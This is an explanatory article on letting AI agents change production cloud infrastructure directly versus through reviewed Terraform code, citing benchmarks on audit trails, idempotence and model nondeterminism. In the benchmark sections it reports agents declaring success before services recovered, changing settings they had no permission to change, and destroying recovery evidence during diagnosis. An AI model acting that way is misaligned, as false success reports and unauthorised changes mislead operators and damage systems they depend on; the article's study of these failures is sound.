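# Auditing AI agents that run production systems: one-off operations compared with infrastructure code

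## What is the difference between asking an agent for a change and making it through code?

A production system is the set of live servers, networks and databases that real users depend on. Many companies rent theirs from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, and they constantly add servers, resize databases, and open and close network ports. An AI agent, meaning a language model connected to software that runs commands on its behalf, can make such a change in two ways. In direct operation, the agent carries out a plain-language request at once by calling commands or cloud interfaces, and no reviewed file describes the change beforehand. In the second method, the agent writes infrastructure code, which consists of version-controlled files that declare what the system should contain. A tool such as Terraform then changes the system to match the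 files. The two methods leave very different records for someone who later has to establish what changed and who authorized it.

### The common layer underneath

A cloud customer changes rented infrastructure by sending requests to the provider's application programming interface (API), a fixed set of operations such as creating a virtual machine or deleting a disk. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compares the API to an operating system's system calls. Any task the cloud allows ultimately runs as one or more API calls.

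Few engineers write those calls by hand, because they would have to handle authentication, rate limits and waiting for slow operations themselves. Most use tools that make the calls for them. A web console turns mouse clicks into API calls, a command-line interface does the same for typed commands, and a software development kit (SDK) does it for function calls in a language such as Python. Infrastructure code is more abstract, since the engineer describes a result and the tool works out the calls. Microsoft's documentation says that requests from the portal, the command line and the SDKs all go through Azure Resource Manager, its cloud's management service, which checks the caller's identity and permissions before passing the requests on.

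A click, a command, a Python program or a Terraform file can all create the same firewall rule, and the running system will behave identically in each case. The methods differ in how much anyone wrote down, checked or agreed to before the call went out, and in what remains afterwards.

Infrastructure code is the latest stage in how administrators manage machines. They used to log in to each machine and type their changes. Then they saved the commands in scripts, which was faster, but the scripts still described steps, so the outcome depended on the machine's condition at the start. For example, a simple script that creates a server will create a second one if somebody runs it twice. Cloud management developed similarly. According to *Simplifying Cloud Management with Cloudless Computing* (Qiu, Kon and colleagues, 2023), customers traditionally used each provider's API or built their infrastructure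 by clicking through web portals, which engineers call ClickOps, before frameworks let them define the infrastructure they wanted in a program. The dominant framework is HashiCorp's Terraform, which had 62% of the market in 2025 according to *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025).

### How infrastructure code makes a change

The cycle starts when an engineer declares each resource in a block of text in a configuration file. A block might specify a server of a certain size or a network with a certain address range. The files are stored in a version control system such as Git, which keeps every earlier version with its recorded author and a message about the edit.

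Terraform also keeps a state file, whose main purpose, according to HashiCorp's *State* page, is to bind each resource declared in the code to one object in the cloud. The code describes what should exist, the state file records what Terraform last found, and the cloud holds the actual settings. As Yang and colleagues point out, the cloud offers no central view of those settings, so an engineer has to know that a machine exists before querying it.

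Next, the command `terraform plan` reads the live settings of the resources under management, compares them with the code and lists the actions that would make the two match, without changing anything. Qiu and colleagues explain that the list is based on a graph of dependencies, which the tool uses to put its API calls in a workable order. For example, a firewall rule depends on the firewall it belongs to.

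A plan is worth reading because it can contain unexpected changes. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan*, changing one input value produces a plan with 1 resource to add, 0 to change and 1 to destroy. Terraform cannot update that attribute in place, so it has to delete the resource and create a new one. The resource in the tutorial is a randomly generated name, so losing it does little harm, but the same line in a plan for a database would need much closer review.

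Terraform does not require a second person to review a change. Teams add that step themselves, usually with a pull request, which is a proposal to merge an edit into the main version of the code. Colleagues can read and comment on the edit before it is merged. Teams can also attach the plan and use automated rules, known as policy as code, to test the planned values. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* page warns that the system may change between an early plan and the final one, so that the edit no longer has the effect the reviewer saw. It advises checking the final plan before applying it.

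The last step is `terraform apply`, which makes the API calls and updates the state file. Run on its own, the command creates a new plan and waits for someone to type "yes". If the engineer gives it a saved plan, it makes only the changes in that file and does not ask for confirmation. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* page explains that Terraform treats passing the file as approval. This is the usual method in a pipeline, a server that runs a fixed series of steps whenever the code changes. The `-auto-approve` option skips the question even without a saved plan. A completed apply therefore doesn't prove that a person looked at the plan, so whoever designs the pipeline has to include a step for human review.

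### What happens in an agent session

A language model cannot run a command itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a contract in which the application specifies the available operations and their inputs, and the model emits a structured request. Software outside the model then runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, each request has an identifier, a tool name and a set of inputs, and the application can mark a result as an error. A tool may do something as narrow as looking up one invoice, or it may be a shell, which runs any command its account permits.

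In each round of the session, the application sends the model the conversation so far, the model replies with tool calls, and the application runs them. This repeats until the model replies with a final answer. The transcript is the stored record of the session's instructions, calls, results and stated reasons.

Failed calls are routine, and the agent normally tries again. Yang and colleagues built prototype agents for Azure on GPT-4-generation models, now long out of date, and found that many failures came from wrong resource settings or commands in an invalid order. On repeated trials, the agents could sometimes fetch the error logs and correct themselves. Such a retry is a new decision, and the second command may be quite different from the first. An ordinary software library, by contrast, retries by sending the identical request again when no answer arrives.

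Terraform computes its list of changes before it makes the first one, so a person can review the whole list in advance. An agent in a session chooses each command after seeing the result of the previous one, so no complete list exists until the work is over, unless the operator makes the agent write a plan and stick to it.

### A firewall rule at 3 a.m.

Suppose a company runs a payments service on AWS. At 3 a.m. a partner company moves to a new server, and the payments service's firewall, which AWS calls a security group, blocks that server. The on-call engineer has to let the new server's address, 203.0.113.25, reach port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.

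In direct operation, the engineer asks the agent in plain words to let the partner's new server through the firewall. The agent might first refer to the firewall, an AWS security group, by its name, "payments". That call would fail because names work only for groups in the account's default network and all others require an ID, according to AWS's *authorize-security-group-ingress* reference page. The agent then lists the groups, finds the ID and issues a corrected command.

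```
aws ec2 authorize-security-group-ingress \
    --group-id sg-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890 \
    --protocol tcp \
    --port 443 \
    --cidr 203.0.113.25/32
```

The `/32` limits the rule to a single address. AWS returns a confirmation and an identifier for the new rule, and the partner's traffic gets through after a small delay at most. The command doesn't include a reason for the change. AWS provides an optional description field of up to 255 characters, but the short form of the command used here has no place for it. The `--dry-run` option checks whether the caller has permission to make the change but, unlike Terraform's plan, doesn't preview the effect.

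Through code, the engineer (or an agent working for the engineer) adds a block to the file that declares the payments firewall.

```
resource "aws_security_group_rule" "partner_https" {
  type              = "ingress"
  protocol          = "tcp"
  from_port         = 443
  to_port           = 443
  cidr_blocks       = ["203.0.113.25/32"]
  security_group_id = aws_security_group.payments.id
}
```

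The pull request explains that the partner has moved servers. The pipeline runs a plan and attaches the output, here in abridged form:

```
  # aws_security_group_rule.partner_https will be created
  + resource "aws_security_group_rule" "partner_https" {
      + cidr_blocks = ["203.0.113.25/32"]
      + from_port   = 443
      + protocol    = "tcp"
      + to_port     = 443
      + type        = "ingress"
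      ...
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

Someone wakes a second engineer, who reads the plan and approves it. The pipeline applies the saved plan, and Terraform calls the AWS API and records the new rule in its state file. The partner gets the same access that the direct command would have given, but later.

The direct command causes a problem later because the rule exists in AWS but not in the code. Engineers call this mismatch drift. HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift* tutorial deliberately creates drift with the same AWS command and port 8080, and warns that an ordinary apply would then try to reverse the manual changes to the server that Terraform manages.

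### Four arrangements

The two versions of the 3 a.m. change are the ends of a range, and an organisation can set up an agent's access in at least four ways.

The loosest arrangement is free direct operation, in which the agent has a shell and a set of credentials and writes and runs its own commands. Only the permissions on those credentials limit what it can do.

With restricted tools, the operator gives the agent a short list of operations instead of a shell. One operation might add a firewall rule that lets a single address reach a named service, and reject any broader rule. The tool can also record the address, the service, the engineer who requested the change, and the date the rule expires. The agent still decides on the spot, and nobody has reviewed a file, but the change has a fixed form and leaves a record that another program can read.

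Prepared workflows let people make more of the decisions in advance. They write and test the steps during the day, and at 3 a.m. the agent picks a workflow and supplies the specific values. For the partner's server, the steps might be to check the address against a list of known partners, add the rule, test the connection and open a ticket. Human operators already work like this in emergencies, using products such as AWS Systems Manager Automation. This approach is more predictable but less flexible. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* contrasts workflows, in which predefined code paths direct the model, with agents that change what they do based on intermediate results.

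Finally, the agent can write code that a pipeline applies. The agent edits the file and opens the pull request. It needs no credentials that can change AWS, because the pipeline holds them.

A team can therefore use agents and code together. A prepared workflow is code that an agent runs, and a pull request may contain code that an agent wrote. An agent can also add the rule directly at 3 a.m. and propose the matching code in the morning. In the Microsoft blog post *Platform Engineering for the Agentic AI era* (2026), Arnaud Lheureux and David Wright, giving their own views, write that agents "operate through IaC today; they do not replace it" (IaC stands for infrastructure as code). They expect policies, architecture documents and the agent's own execution trace to become the authoritative record, with infrastructure code reduced to one output format among several. They offer design patterns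 but no measurements, and their employer sells the coding agent they recommend, so their forecast is best read as what one vendor's staff would like to happen.

Using infrastructure code does not guarantee that anyone can review a change before it happens. One prototype that Yang and colleagues tested used Terraform to create new machines in two steps on average, one to write the configuration and one to deploy it, with no review in between. When an agent writes a file and applies it seconds later with `-auto-approve`, its operator gains a somewhat useful file to read the next day but has no more chance to stop the change than with a direct command.

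### Three tests

Whether an arrangement is good enough depends on what an organisation needs from it, and three properties cover most of that.

A change is reproducible if making it again from the same starting point gives the same result. This matters when another engineer has to make the change in a backup region or rebuild the firewall after an accident has wiped it out. It must also be clear what is being repeated, because rerunning the exact AWS command is different from giving an agent the same plain-language request again.

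An audit trail is the set of records that let a third party establish who changed what, when, why and with whose authority. Cloud providers supply part of it automatically. AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, records every call to the API that controls its virtual servers and their firewalls, including calls made by clicking in the console. Each record includes the caller's identity, the time, the source address and the details of the request. CloudTrail keeps 90 days of this history by default. For the partner's rule, an auditor would find an identity, a port and an address range, but would need another source, such as the transcript or the pull request, to learn that the partner had moved servers and that an engineer had asked for the change.

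The blast radius of a change is the set of systems and data it can damage if it is faulty. In the running example, if the agent writes `0.0.0.0/0`, which stands for every address on the internet, instead of the partner's single address, one command opens the payments port to everyone. The same mistake in a Terraform file does the same damage if the reviewer misses it, and it opens twenty firewalls if twenty services share that file.

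## Why let an agent act directly on a production system?

Direct operation leaves no reviewed file, and nobody sees a full list of the changes beforehand. Its supporters accept these drawbacks for four reasons. An agent can respond quickly in an incident, and it can inspect the live system, which code describes poorly. Nobody has to maintain code for temporary resources. Some supporters also think a plain-language specification can replace code as the lasting record.

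Most companies already have infrastructure when they choose between the two methods. *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by the cloud management company Firefly, in which only 6% of practitioners reported that code covered all their infrastructure. An agent at most companies will therefore come across resources that no code file describes.

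### Speed in an incident

In April 2026 AWS made its operations agent generally available as AWS DevOps Agent, which it now sells as AWS Ops Agent. Madhu Balaji, an AWS architect, argued for the agent by describing an engineer paged at 2 a.m. who has to compare data from several monitoring tools, trace dependencies between services and form hypotheses. Balaji wrote that this work routinely takes hours, as InfoQ (2026) reported. AWS advertises that the agent cuts it to minutes.

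All of Balaji's hours go into investigation, which needs only read access. An agent could investigate at full speed and then open a pull request. Direct operation removes the delay after that point. In the payments example, the agent can write the Terraform block about as fast as the AWS command, but the company then waits for a second engineer to wake up and for the pipeline to run. If a failure is spreading between services, that wait may do more harm than a poor record of the change.

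In *Agentic AI is reintroducing ClickOps*, Francis Dortort argues that agents should only propose changes, but he allows an exception for a cascading failure at 3 a.m. The agent could then make only reversible changes, such as adding capacity or rolling back a release. It would write a machine-readable record before each change, and someone would copy the change into the code afterwards. Dortort's rules also block changes to security groups, so the agent couldn't let the partner's new server through. One command can remove a security group rule, so the block seems strict, but removing the rule wouldn't undo an intrusion that happened while a port was wrongly open.

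### Looking at the live system

An agent diagnosing a fault has to query the running system, because Terraform files don't show that a disk is filling up or that one request in ten is failing.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) recorded the tool calls agents made during simulated incidents. Between 60% and 72% were read-only commands to Kubernetes, a system that runs an application's components across a group of machines. The agents ran about 19 to 28 of these commands before first attempting a repair. This is good evidence for giving agents live access, but most of that access can be read-only.

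Even inspecting a system can damage it, though. In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a damaged database whose most recent changes were still in a separate log file. Opening the database before copying that file could discard the evidence needed to recover the data. They found harmful diagnosis of this kind in 13 of the 18 combinations of agent software and model tested.

### The Michigan experiment

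The most direct comparison of interfaces is a 2025 experiment by Yang and colleagues, who built four agents to manage virtual machines on Azure. One wrote Python programs using Azure's SDK, one wrote shell commands, one wrote Terraform code, and one clicked through the web portal.

For provisioning, the agents had to create one machine, then three machines on a shared network, then three machines behind a load balancer, which divides traffic among them. Each agent tried each task eight times with differently worded prompts, and a trial failed if it took more than 100 steps. A step is a single action, such as generating code or clicking a button. For updates, the agents had to attach a disk, turn on boot diagnostics, and convert a standard machine to a "spot" machine, a cheaper type that Azure can take back at short notice. The five monitoring tasks included finding a machine's status and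 its public address. The table gives the success rates, with the average number of steps in brackets.

| Agent's interface | Provisioning | Updates | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python SDK | 0.67 (4.5) | 0.67 (2.0) | 0.80 (1.25) |
| Command line | 1.0 (1.6) | 0.67 (3.0) | 0.80 (1.0) |
| Terraform | 1.0 (2.0) | 0.33 (5.0) | 0.40 (2.5) |
| Web portal | 0.33 (46.0) | 0.67 (20.0) | 1.0 (2.75) |

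The Terraform agent matched the command-line agent at creating machines but did much worse at monitoring and updates. On monitoring, it invented code that wasn't Terraform and called outdated functions. It needed eight steps to read the disk details that the command-line agent fetched in one. The researchers blame its poor update score on the model's limited context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), which prevented the agent from passing Terraform's whole state file to the model. They expected a longer window to help.

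The Terraform agent did best on the conversion to a spot machine, which Azure can do only by destroying the old machine and building a new one. The agent changed one attribute in the file, and Terraform handled the teardown and rebuild. The other three agents had to save an image of the machine, delete the machine and create another from the image, but they failed to save the image.

These numbers are weak evidence. With three update tasks, rates of 0.33 and 0.67 look like one success and two, so the gap may be a single task. The Terraform, SDK and command-line agents ran on Azure Copilot, which was based on GPT-4, and the web agent ran on GPT-4o. Models of that generation were especially weak at Terraform. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which GPT-4 solved 86.6% of Python problems but only 19.36% of Terraform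 tasks.

Project Vera's *The quest for AI Agents as DevOps* (2026), a later summary by the same researchers, says the command-line and SDK agents struggled with updates while the web agent did better, but all three score 0.67 in the table. Its recommendations fit the data better: the command line for fast provisioning, Terraform for large updates, and the portal for monitoring and debugging. Mixing interfaces this way creates drift unless the code is updated afterwards.

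### What operations agents can do in 2026

The main 2026 benchmarks test how well agents repair running systems. They don't compare infrastructure code with direct commands, but they are still the best evidence on whether an agent can be trusted with direct access.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, October 2026) reports 3,000 attempts to repair 20 faults in realistic applications, including an online shop and a workplace chat service. Each agent had an hour. To pass, it had to restore the service while traffic continued, make only permitted changes and leave a repair that survived a restart or a repeat of the original trigger. The best configuration passed 64.3% of the time.

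The agents were fast, taking their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. But of the 1,638 attempts that included every action in the reference solution, only 59% passed. In about half of those that failed, the agent declared success before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog of messages was still clearing. Most of the rest failed a safety check, often because the agent kept changing settings after it had fixed the fault.

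Two other kinds of failure are relevant to the choice between commands and code. In 782 of the 1,948 failed attempts, the repair was in place when the agent finished but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. In 448, the agent changed a setting it had no permission to change. Gao and colleagues also found that some repairs did not last, in a study of 12 tasks where the agents had full administrator rights. The best combination of agent and model, Anthropic's Claude Code with Fable 5, completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly. Across all 18 combinations, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, but only 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last. One cause was that agents changed a live setting without saving it to the configuration the machine reads at startup.

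Agents have more trouble with unfamiliar faults. Clark and colleagues tested slightly older models in May 2026, and their agents repaired between 40% and 79% of the simulated failures. Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the problems taken from earlier benchmarks, but only 28.2% of new kinds, such as disk errors and overloads that continue after their cause is gone. When the diagnosis was wrong, agents still repaired the fault in 22% to 62% of runs. An auditor who relied on the agent's diagnosis in one of those runs would have a false explanation for a change that worked.

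In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), faults arrive continuously and overlap, and the best score was 41.3 out of 100. Agents often located the faults but rarely repaired them in time as the load grew, which weakens the case for using agents for their speed in the incidents where speed matters most. Fu and colleagues also cite a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%.

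### What cloud providers let their own agents do

The providers' products give a rough idea of how much direct operation the providers think is safe. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can run any Azure command, including one that grants someone a new role and its permissions. Read commands run immediately. In review mode, the default, the agent has to ask a person before it changes Azure infrastructure. In autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends review mode for production systems and critical infrastructure, and autonomous mode for non-production systems and trusted recurring tasks. An administrator can still turn on autonomous mode in production.

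AWS Ops Agent starts investigating as soon as an alert arrives, with nobody present. Other outside events can also trigger it. Before acting, the agent checks that the action is safe, and afterwards it confirms that the problem is gone. CloudTrail attributes the action to the agent.

On December 1, 2026, AWS released a preview of AWS Greenlight, which uses mathematical logic to prove that an agent will stay within rules its owner has set. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, describes it as an answer to agents that constantly wait for human approval. The proof doesn't show that the rules are adequate. If they allow the agent to open port 443 to any single address, the agent can open it to the wrong one without breaking them.

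### Temporary resources and written specifications

If an engineer needs a test server for an afternoon, writing a Terraform file, getting it reviewed and deleting it the next day is a lot of work for something nobody will rebuild. Yang and colleagues consider the command line well suited to small one-off tests and queries.

The argument is sound for a temporary resource that holds nothing important, provided somebody removes it. Terraform's state file lists everything it created, whereas an agent working by direct command has to find what it left behind. Agents did worst at cleanup in Gao and colleagues' tests, passing 38.9% of the cleanup checks. Those checks came from only two tasks and covered things like an incident marker left open, so they are weak evidence about forgotten servers. Skipping the infrastructure code also saves less work now that an agent can write it.

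*AI-Enhanced Infrastructure*, an essay by an engineer with a decade of cloud experience, makes a more ambitious proposal for permanent systems. It argues for replacing most Terraform modules (reusable packages of code) with plain-language documents. The essay criticizes modules with 47 or 63 input variables that still don't do quite what a team needs. A short document would specify that the payments service has three to ten copies, a PostgreSQL 15 database and seven days of backups. An agent would turn that into Terraform code or direct API calls. When requirements changed, engineers would edit the document and regenerate the rest.

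The essay requires a person to review the plan before every change. Given that condition, its argument is mainly about what engineers should write, and Terraform could still make the changes. The sample document also gives the database's version, size and backup period but not which addresses may connect to it, so the agent has to decide. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), Fu and colleagues tested agents on similarly underspecified operations requests and reported that the agents exceeded the intended limits in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs.

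Lheureux and Wright of Microsoft go further and forecast that policies and agent traces will replace code as the record. Their March 2026 post says code is still the "canonical ledger" because it describes the desired state predictably, keeps a versioned history, produces plans that people can review, and provides a way to correct drift. A version control system can keep the history of a policy document just as well, but the other functions are harder to replace. A policy might allow partners to connect on port 443, but it wouldn't list the partners that connect today, and an engineer rebuilding the payments firewall needs that list. The agent's traces might contain it, scattered across every session that involved the firewall.

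### The case for keeping code

Kief Morris, who writes the website Infrastructure as Code, uses coding agents to build AWS infrastructure for a personal copy of OpenClaw, an AI assistant. Morris found that an agent working without infrastructure code did a messy job. It needed several tries to find a working command, casually destroyed data and configuration, and once started building a Slack connection that OpenClaw already had. When asked for a minor change, it replaced a solid implementation with a slower one. Morris compares this to working with an old-school system administrator who likes to build everything by hand.

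Morris then used Swamp, an infrastructure tool designed for agents. When Morris moved to a new AWS account, the agent used the existing code as a starting point and copied the relevant parts. Morris says this was much faster than working from a specification or a list of the existing resources. Code also lets Morris test a change on a disposable copy of the system first. This is one person's account of a small project, with no measurements, but the failures resemble those in the benchmarks.

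Dortort objects that direct operation brings back undocumented changes, which companies spent about a decade getting engineers to stop making by hand. Dortort also expects agents to make more of them. A person might cause a handful of mismatches with the code in a week, while an agent might cause dozens in an hour. These figures are illustrative, and Dortort reports no measurements. Engineers would then see so many unexpected differences in their Terraform plans that they would stop reading the plans.

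CloudTrail records calls to AWS's servers and firewalls regardless of what the agent logs, so Dortort goes too far in writing that a direct change leaves no audit trail except what the agent chose to log. The stronger point is that a log of past changes doesn't describe what should exist. For example, CloudTrail's record that someone added the partner's rule at 3 a.m. doesn't show whether the company still wants the rule in June.

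### What better models change

Models are improving quickly at this work. Averaged over all reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5 passed 36% of attempts in Fu and colleagues' tests, and its successor, Opus 5.5, passed 54%. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less. Across eight models, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled.

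If models keep improving, Morris's complaints about clumsy agents will be much weaker, and so will the Michigan case against Terraform, which relied on a short context window and on models that wrote Terraform badly. Better models also make it easier to combine direct repairs with infrastructure code, since an agent that repairs a fault directly can write the matching code within minutes.

Other arguments depend little on the agent's skill. Agents will still need live access for diagnosis, because a Terraform file doesn't contain the current error rate. Waking a second engineer to review a change will also take as long as it does now. An argument against direct access remains too, since even a well-chosen firewall rule will be missing from the code if the agent adds it directly, and an engineer who finds it later will have as much trouble working out whether it belongs there as with a careless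 one.

Better models also don't remove the problem of coordinating agents. The consultancy mkdev defends Terraform in *Terraform in the AI Agents Age*, partly because Terraform locks its state while it makes changes. The author runs dozens of agent sessions, many on the same code, and the lock keeps them from interfering with each other. In *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) agree that agents need coordination but point out that Terraform only tracks changes made within its own workflow. In their example, one agent tries to delete a virtual machine while another tries to delete and recreate it. If the second agent goes first, the other keeps retrying and may destroy the new machine, even though each agent acted sensibly on the information it had.

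Li and colleagues propose a layer between the agents and the cloud that checks each request against the other agents' requests. They tested an early version on six Azure operations from three sessions. The operations took 33 seconds one at a time and 18 seconds in parallel, but in the parallel run Azure rejected one because another change to the same network was still in progress. With the new layer, all six succeeded in under 26 seconds. The test was very small, but the rejection was caused by the timing of the requests, and a more capable agent with the same view of the network could have hit the same error.

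## Can an agent's operation be repeated with the same result?

Repeating the 3 a.m. firewall change could mean three things: replaying the same AWS command, rebuilding the firewall with the same rules using whatever commands that takes, or giving the agent the same plain-language request and expecting the same decision. If the firewall is accidentally deleted and someone creates a replacement, the old command fails because the new firewall has a different ID. Terraform can still restore the rule. An agent given the original request again might also restore it, or it might open a wider range of addresses.

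To establish what happened, an auditor mostly needs an exact record of the commands rather than a second run. Replaying the commands on a copy of the system can still confirm that they had the recorded effect. Recovery requires the same end state, but the commands can differ. Testing requires the same decision, because a trial predicts what the agent will do later only if the agent handles the same request in much the same way both times.

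### When a Terraform plan repeats

Dortort points out that Terraform always produces the same plan from the same configuration, state and provider data. A provider is the plugin that translates Terraform's resource blocks into API calls for one cloud. Planning is a comparison with no random choice, so the plan can change only if one of its inputs does. These inputs change fairly often.

One input is the provider version. If nobody has fixed it, the pipeline may install a newer provider than the one on the engineer's laptop. Since version 0.14, Terraform has written the chosen versions to a lock file. HashiCorp's *Terraform 0.14 Introduces a Dependency Lock File for Providers* explains that it does this because automated workflows need to duplicate earlier runs exactly. The file also holds checksums, and Terraform will not install a package that matches none of them. HashiCorp's *Dependency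 Lock File* page advises teams to keep the file in version control and review changes to it like any other code. At first the file covered only providers. The forum announcement, *Terraform 0.14*, left external modules for a later release, so teams had to fix module versions themselves.

Old code can also stop working with a newer state file. When a newer provider changes the format of a resource's record in that file, older providers cannot read the record and the plan fails, according to HashiCorp's *Plan fails with Error Resource instance managed by newer provider version*. An engineer who goes back to last year's code and provider may therefore also have to restore an old state file.

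The system can also change between plan and apply. Terraform gives each version of the state file a serial number and stores that number in any saved plan. At apply time, it compares the saved number with the current one and rejects the plan as stale if they differ, according to a reply on HashiCorp's forum (*Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*). The check is sometimes too strict, because editing only the state file makes a plan stale even if nothing meaningful has changed (*Showing what has changed on stale plan*, another forum reply).

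The check compares state files and not the cloud resources themselves, which is a worse problem for a company with agents. If an agent changes the payments firewall by direct command ten minutes after the plan, the state file's serial number stays the same. Terraform then makes the API calls it planned for the earlier firewall. AWS may reject them, or accept them and produce a combination of rules that nobody reviewed.

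Infrastructure code can't recreate data. Terraform can rebuild the payments database with the right version and size, but the database will be empty until someone restores the customer records from a backup.

### Idempotence

An operation is idempotent if running it several times leaves the same result as running it once. "Make sure this rule exists" is idempotent, but "create a server" is not. Idempotence matters in recovery because engineers often have to rerun an operation that stopped halfway without knowing for certain which steps it completed.

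The AWS command in the running example is a borderline case. A second run leaves the firewall unchanged but returns an error because the rule already exists, and that error would halt a script that stops at the first error. *Testing Idempotence for Infrastructure as Code* (Hummer, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2013) would count this as a failure, because its definition requires that once a task has succeeded, every later run must also succeed. A later run must also either change nothing or only move the system towards the state it was already heading for, as when a database server goes from booting to started.

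Researchers tested scripts for Chef, a tool that configures servers and reruns its scripts periodically to undo changes made outside Chef. For each script, they built a graph of the states the machine should pass through and used it to generate test cases. They then ran the script in lightweight containers and recorded what it did to files, packages, services and open ports. Across 3,671 test cases, they found that 92 of about 300 public scripts were not idempotent.

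Chef guarantees idempotence for its built-in resource types, such as a directory or an installed package. It can't do so for shell commands that the author pastes in, and 364 of the 665 public script collections contained at least one block of shell or Ruby code. In one example, a script unpacks, compiles and installs PHP. Its author added a condition that skips these steps if PHP is already installed, since repeating them could make the script fail. But the condition would also skip them if the installed version were outdated.

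The failure rate of nearly a third comes from public Chef scripts in 2013, so it is weak evidence about Terraform today. But the difficulty with shell commands is still relevant, because an agent that operates a system directly works almost entirely through them and usually writes them to work once.

### Why a model can answer the same input differently

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so identical input should give identical output.

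In practice, repeating an agent's operation often gives a different result. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He asked a large Qwen model to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

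He traces the differences to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model server processes requests from many users in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. This shifts the probabilities slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, the model can pick a different one, which changes the rest of the answer. An agent's decision can therefore depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment.

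He's method keeps the additions in the same order for every batch size, and with it all 1,000 answers came out identical. It was slower in a separate test on a smaller model, where a set of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Dortort writes that even recording the exact model, prompt, settings and random seed doesn't guarantee the same output. That is true of an ordinary shared service, but a company that runs its own model with He's method can get that guarantee if it also keeps the same hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the graphics processors also changes the answers, especially in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

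An agent's work on a live system wouldn't be repeatable even if its model always gave the same output for the same input. The agent's input includes the results of its own queries, which contain new timestamps, error counts and identifiers each time.

Long sessions make exact repetition very unlikely. *Agentic Security* (2026) discusses an AI security scanner whose customers got different numbers of findings from unchanged code. If each decision has at most a probability κ of coming out the same way twice, two runs with L decisions match completely with a probability of at most κ^L. With κ = 0.99, this limit is about 90% for 10 decisions and 37% for 100. Taking decisions away from the model therefore helps much more than lowering the temperature, and this is a good reason to use prepared workflows for routine changes.

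### What repeated runs show

Two runs can differ in harmless ways, so it is useful to measure differences in the steps separately from differences in the outcome. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, had six models do 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email, ten times each. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. They generally chose the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1. They were less consistent in the values they passed to those tools, where the overlap averaged 0.69 and fell to 0.52 when the request was ambiguous.

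Variation in the choice of tools was associated with more mistakes. The more consistent half of the model and task combinations produced correct results 90.2% of the time, and the less consistent half 61.2%. Variation in the values passed to the tools did no measurable harm, because a search for "alice" finds the same contact as a search for "Alice". That probably isn't true of firewalls. Two runs can use the same tool in the same order, but if one passes `203.0.113.25/32` and the other passes `203.0.113.0/24`, the second lets in 256 addresses instead of one. The models tested were also old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

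Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one covering general assistant work and the other customer service. They scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task scores 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Scores were low throughout, even with the temperature set to zero for the models that allow it. Overall reliability, as they scored it, had improved only slightly over two years of new models.

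They also found that agents tended to pick similar actions on each run but in a different order, which they say complicates compliance auditing. Many of the models handled simulated tool failures well but did worse when someone reworded the request. A company that tests an agent with a carefully written prompt should therefore also test it with the less careful messages that tired engineers write.

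### One success or ten in a row

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Researchers use two formulas for k attempts, often under the names pass@k and pass^k. With p = 0.9 and k = 10, they give very different numbers:

```
at least one success:   1 - (1 - p)^k  =  1 - 0.1^10  ≈  0.9999999999
success every time:     p^k            =  0.9^10      ≈  0.35
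```

The first formula suits problems such as writing a function that has to pass a set of tests, where failed attempts do little harm and the tests can identify a successful one. Live systems don't meet these conditions. Benchmarks restore the original state before each attempt, but a failed attempt on a production system leaves its changes behind, and the next attempt has to start from there.

The second formula applies to a company that gives its agent ten separate changes and needs all of them to be right. If ten partners move their servers over a year and the agent handles each move correctly 90% of the time, the company has about a one in three chance of finishing the year without a wrong firewall rule. To raise that chance to 90%, the agent would have to handle each move correctly about 99% of the time.

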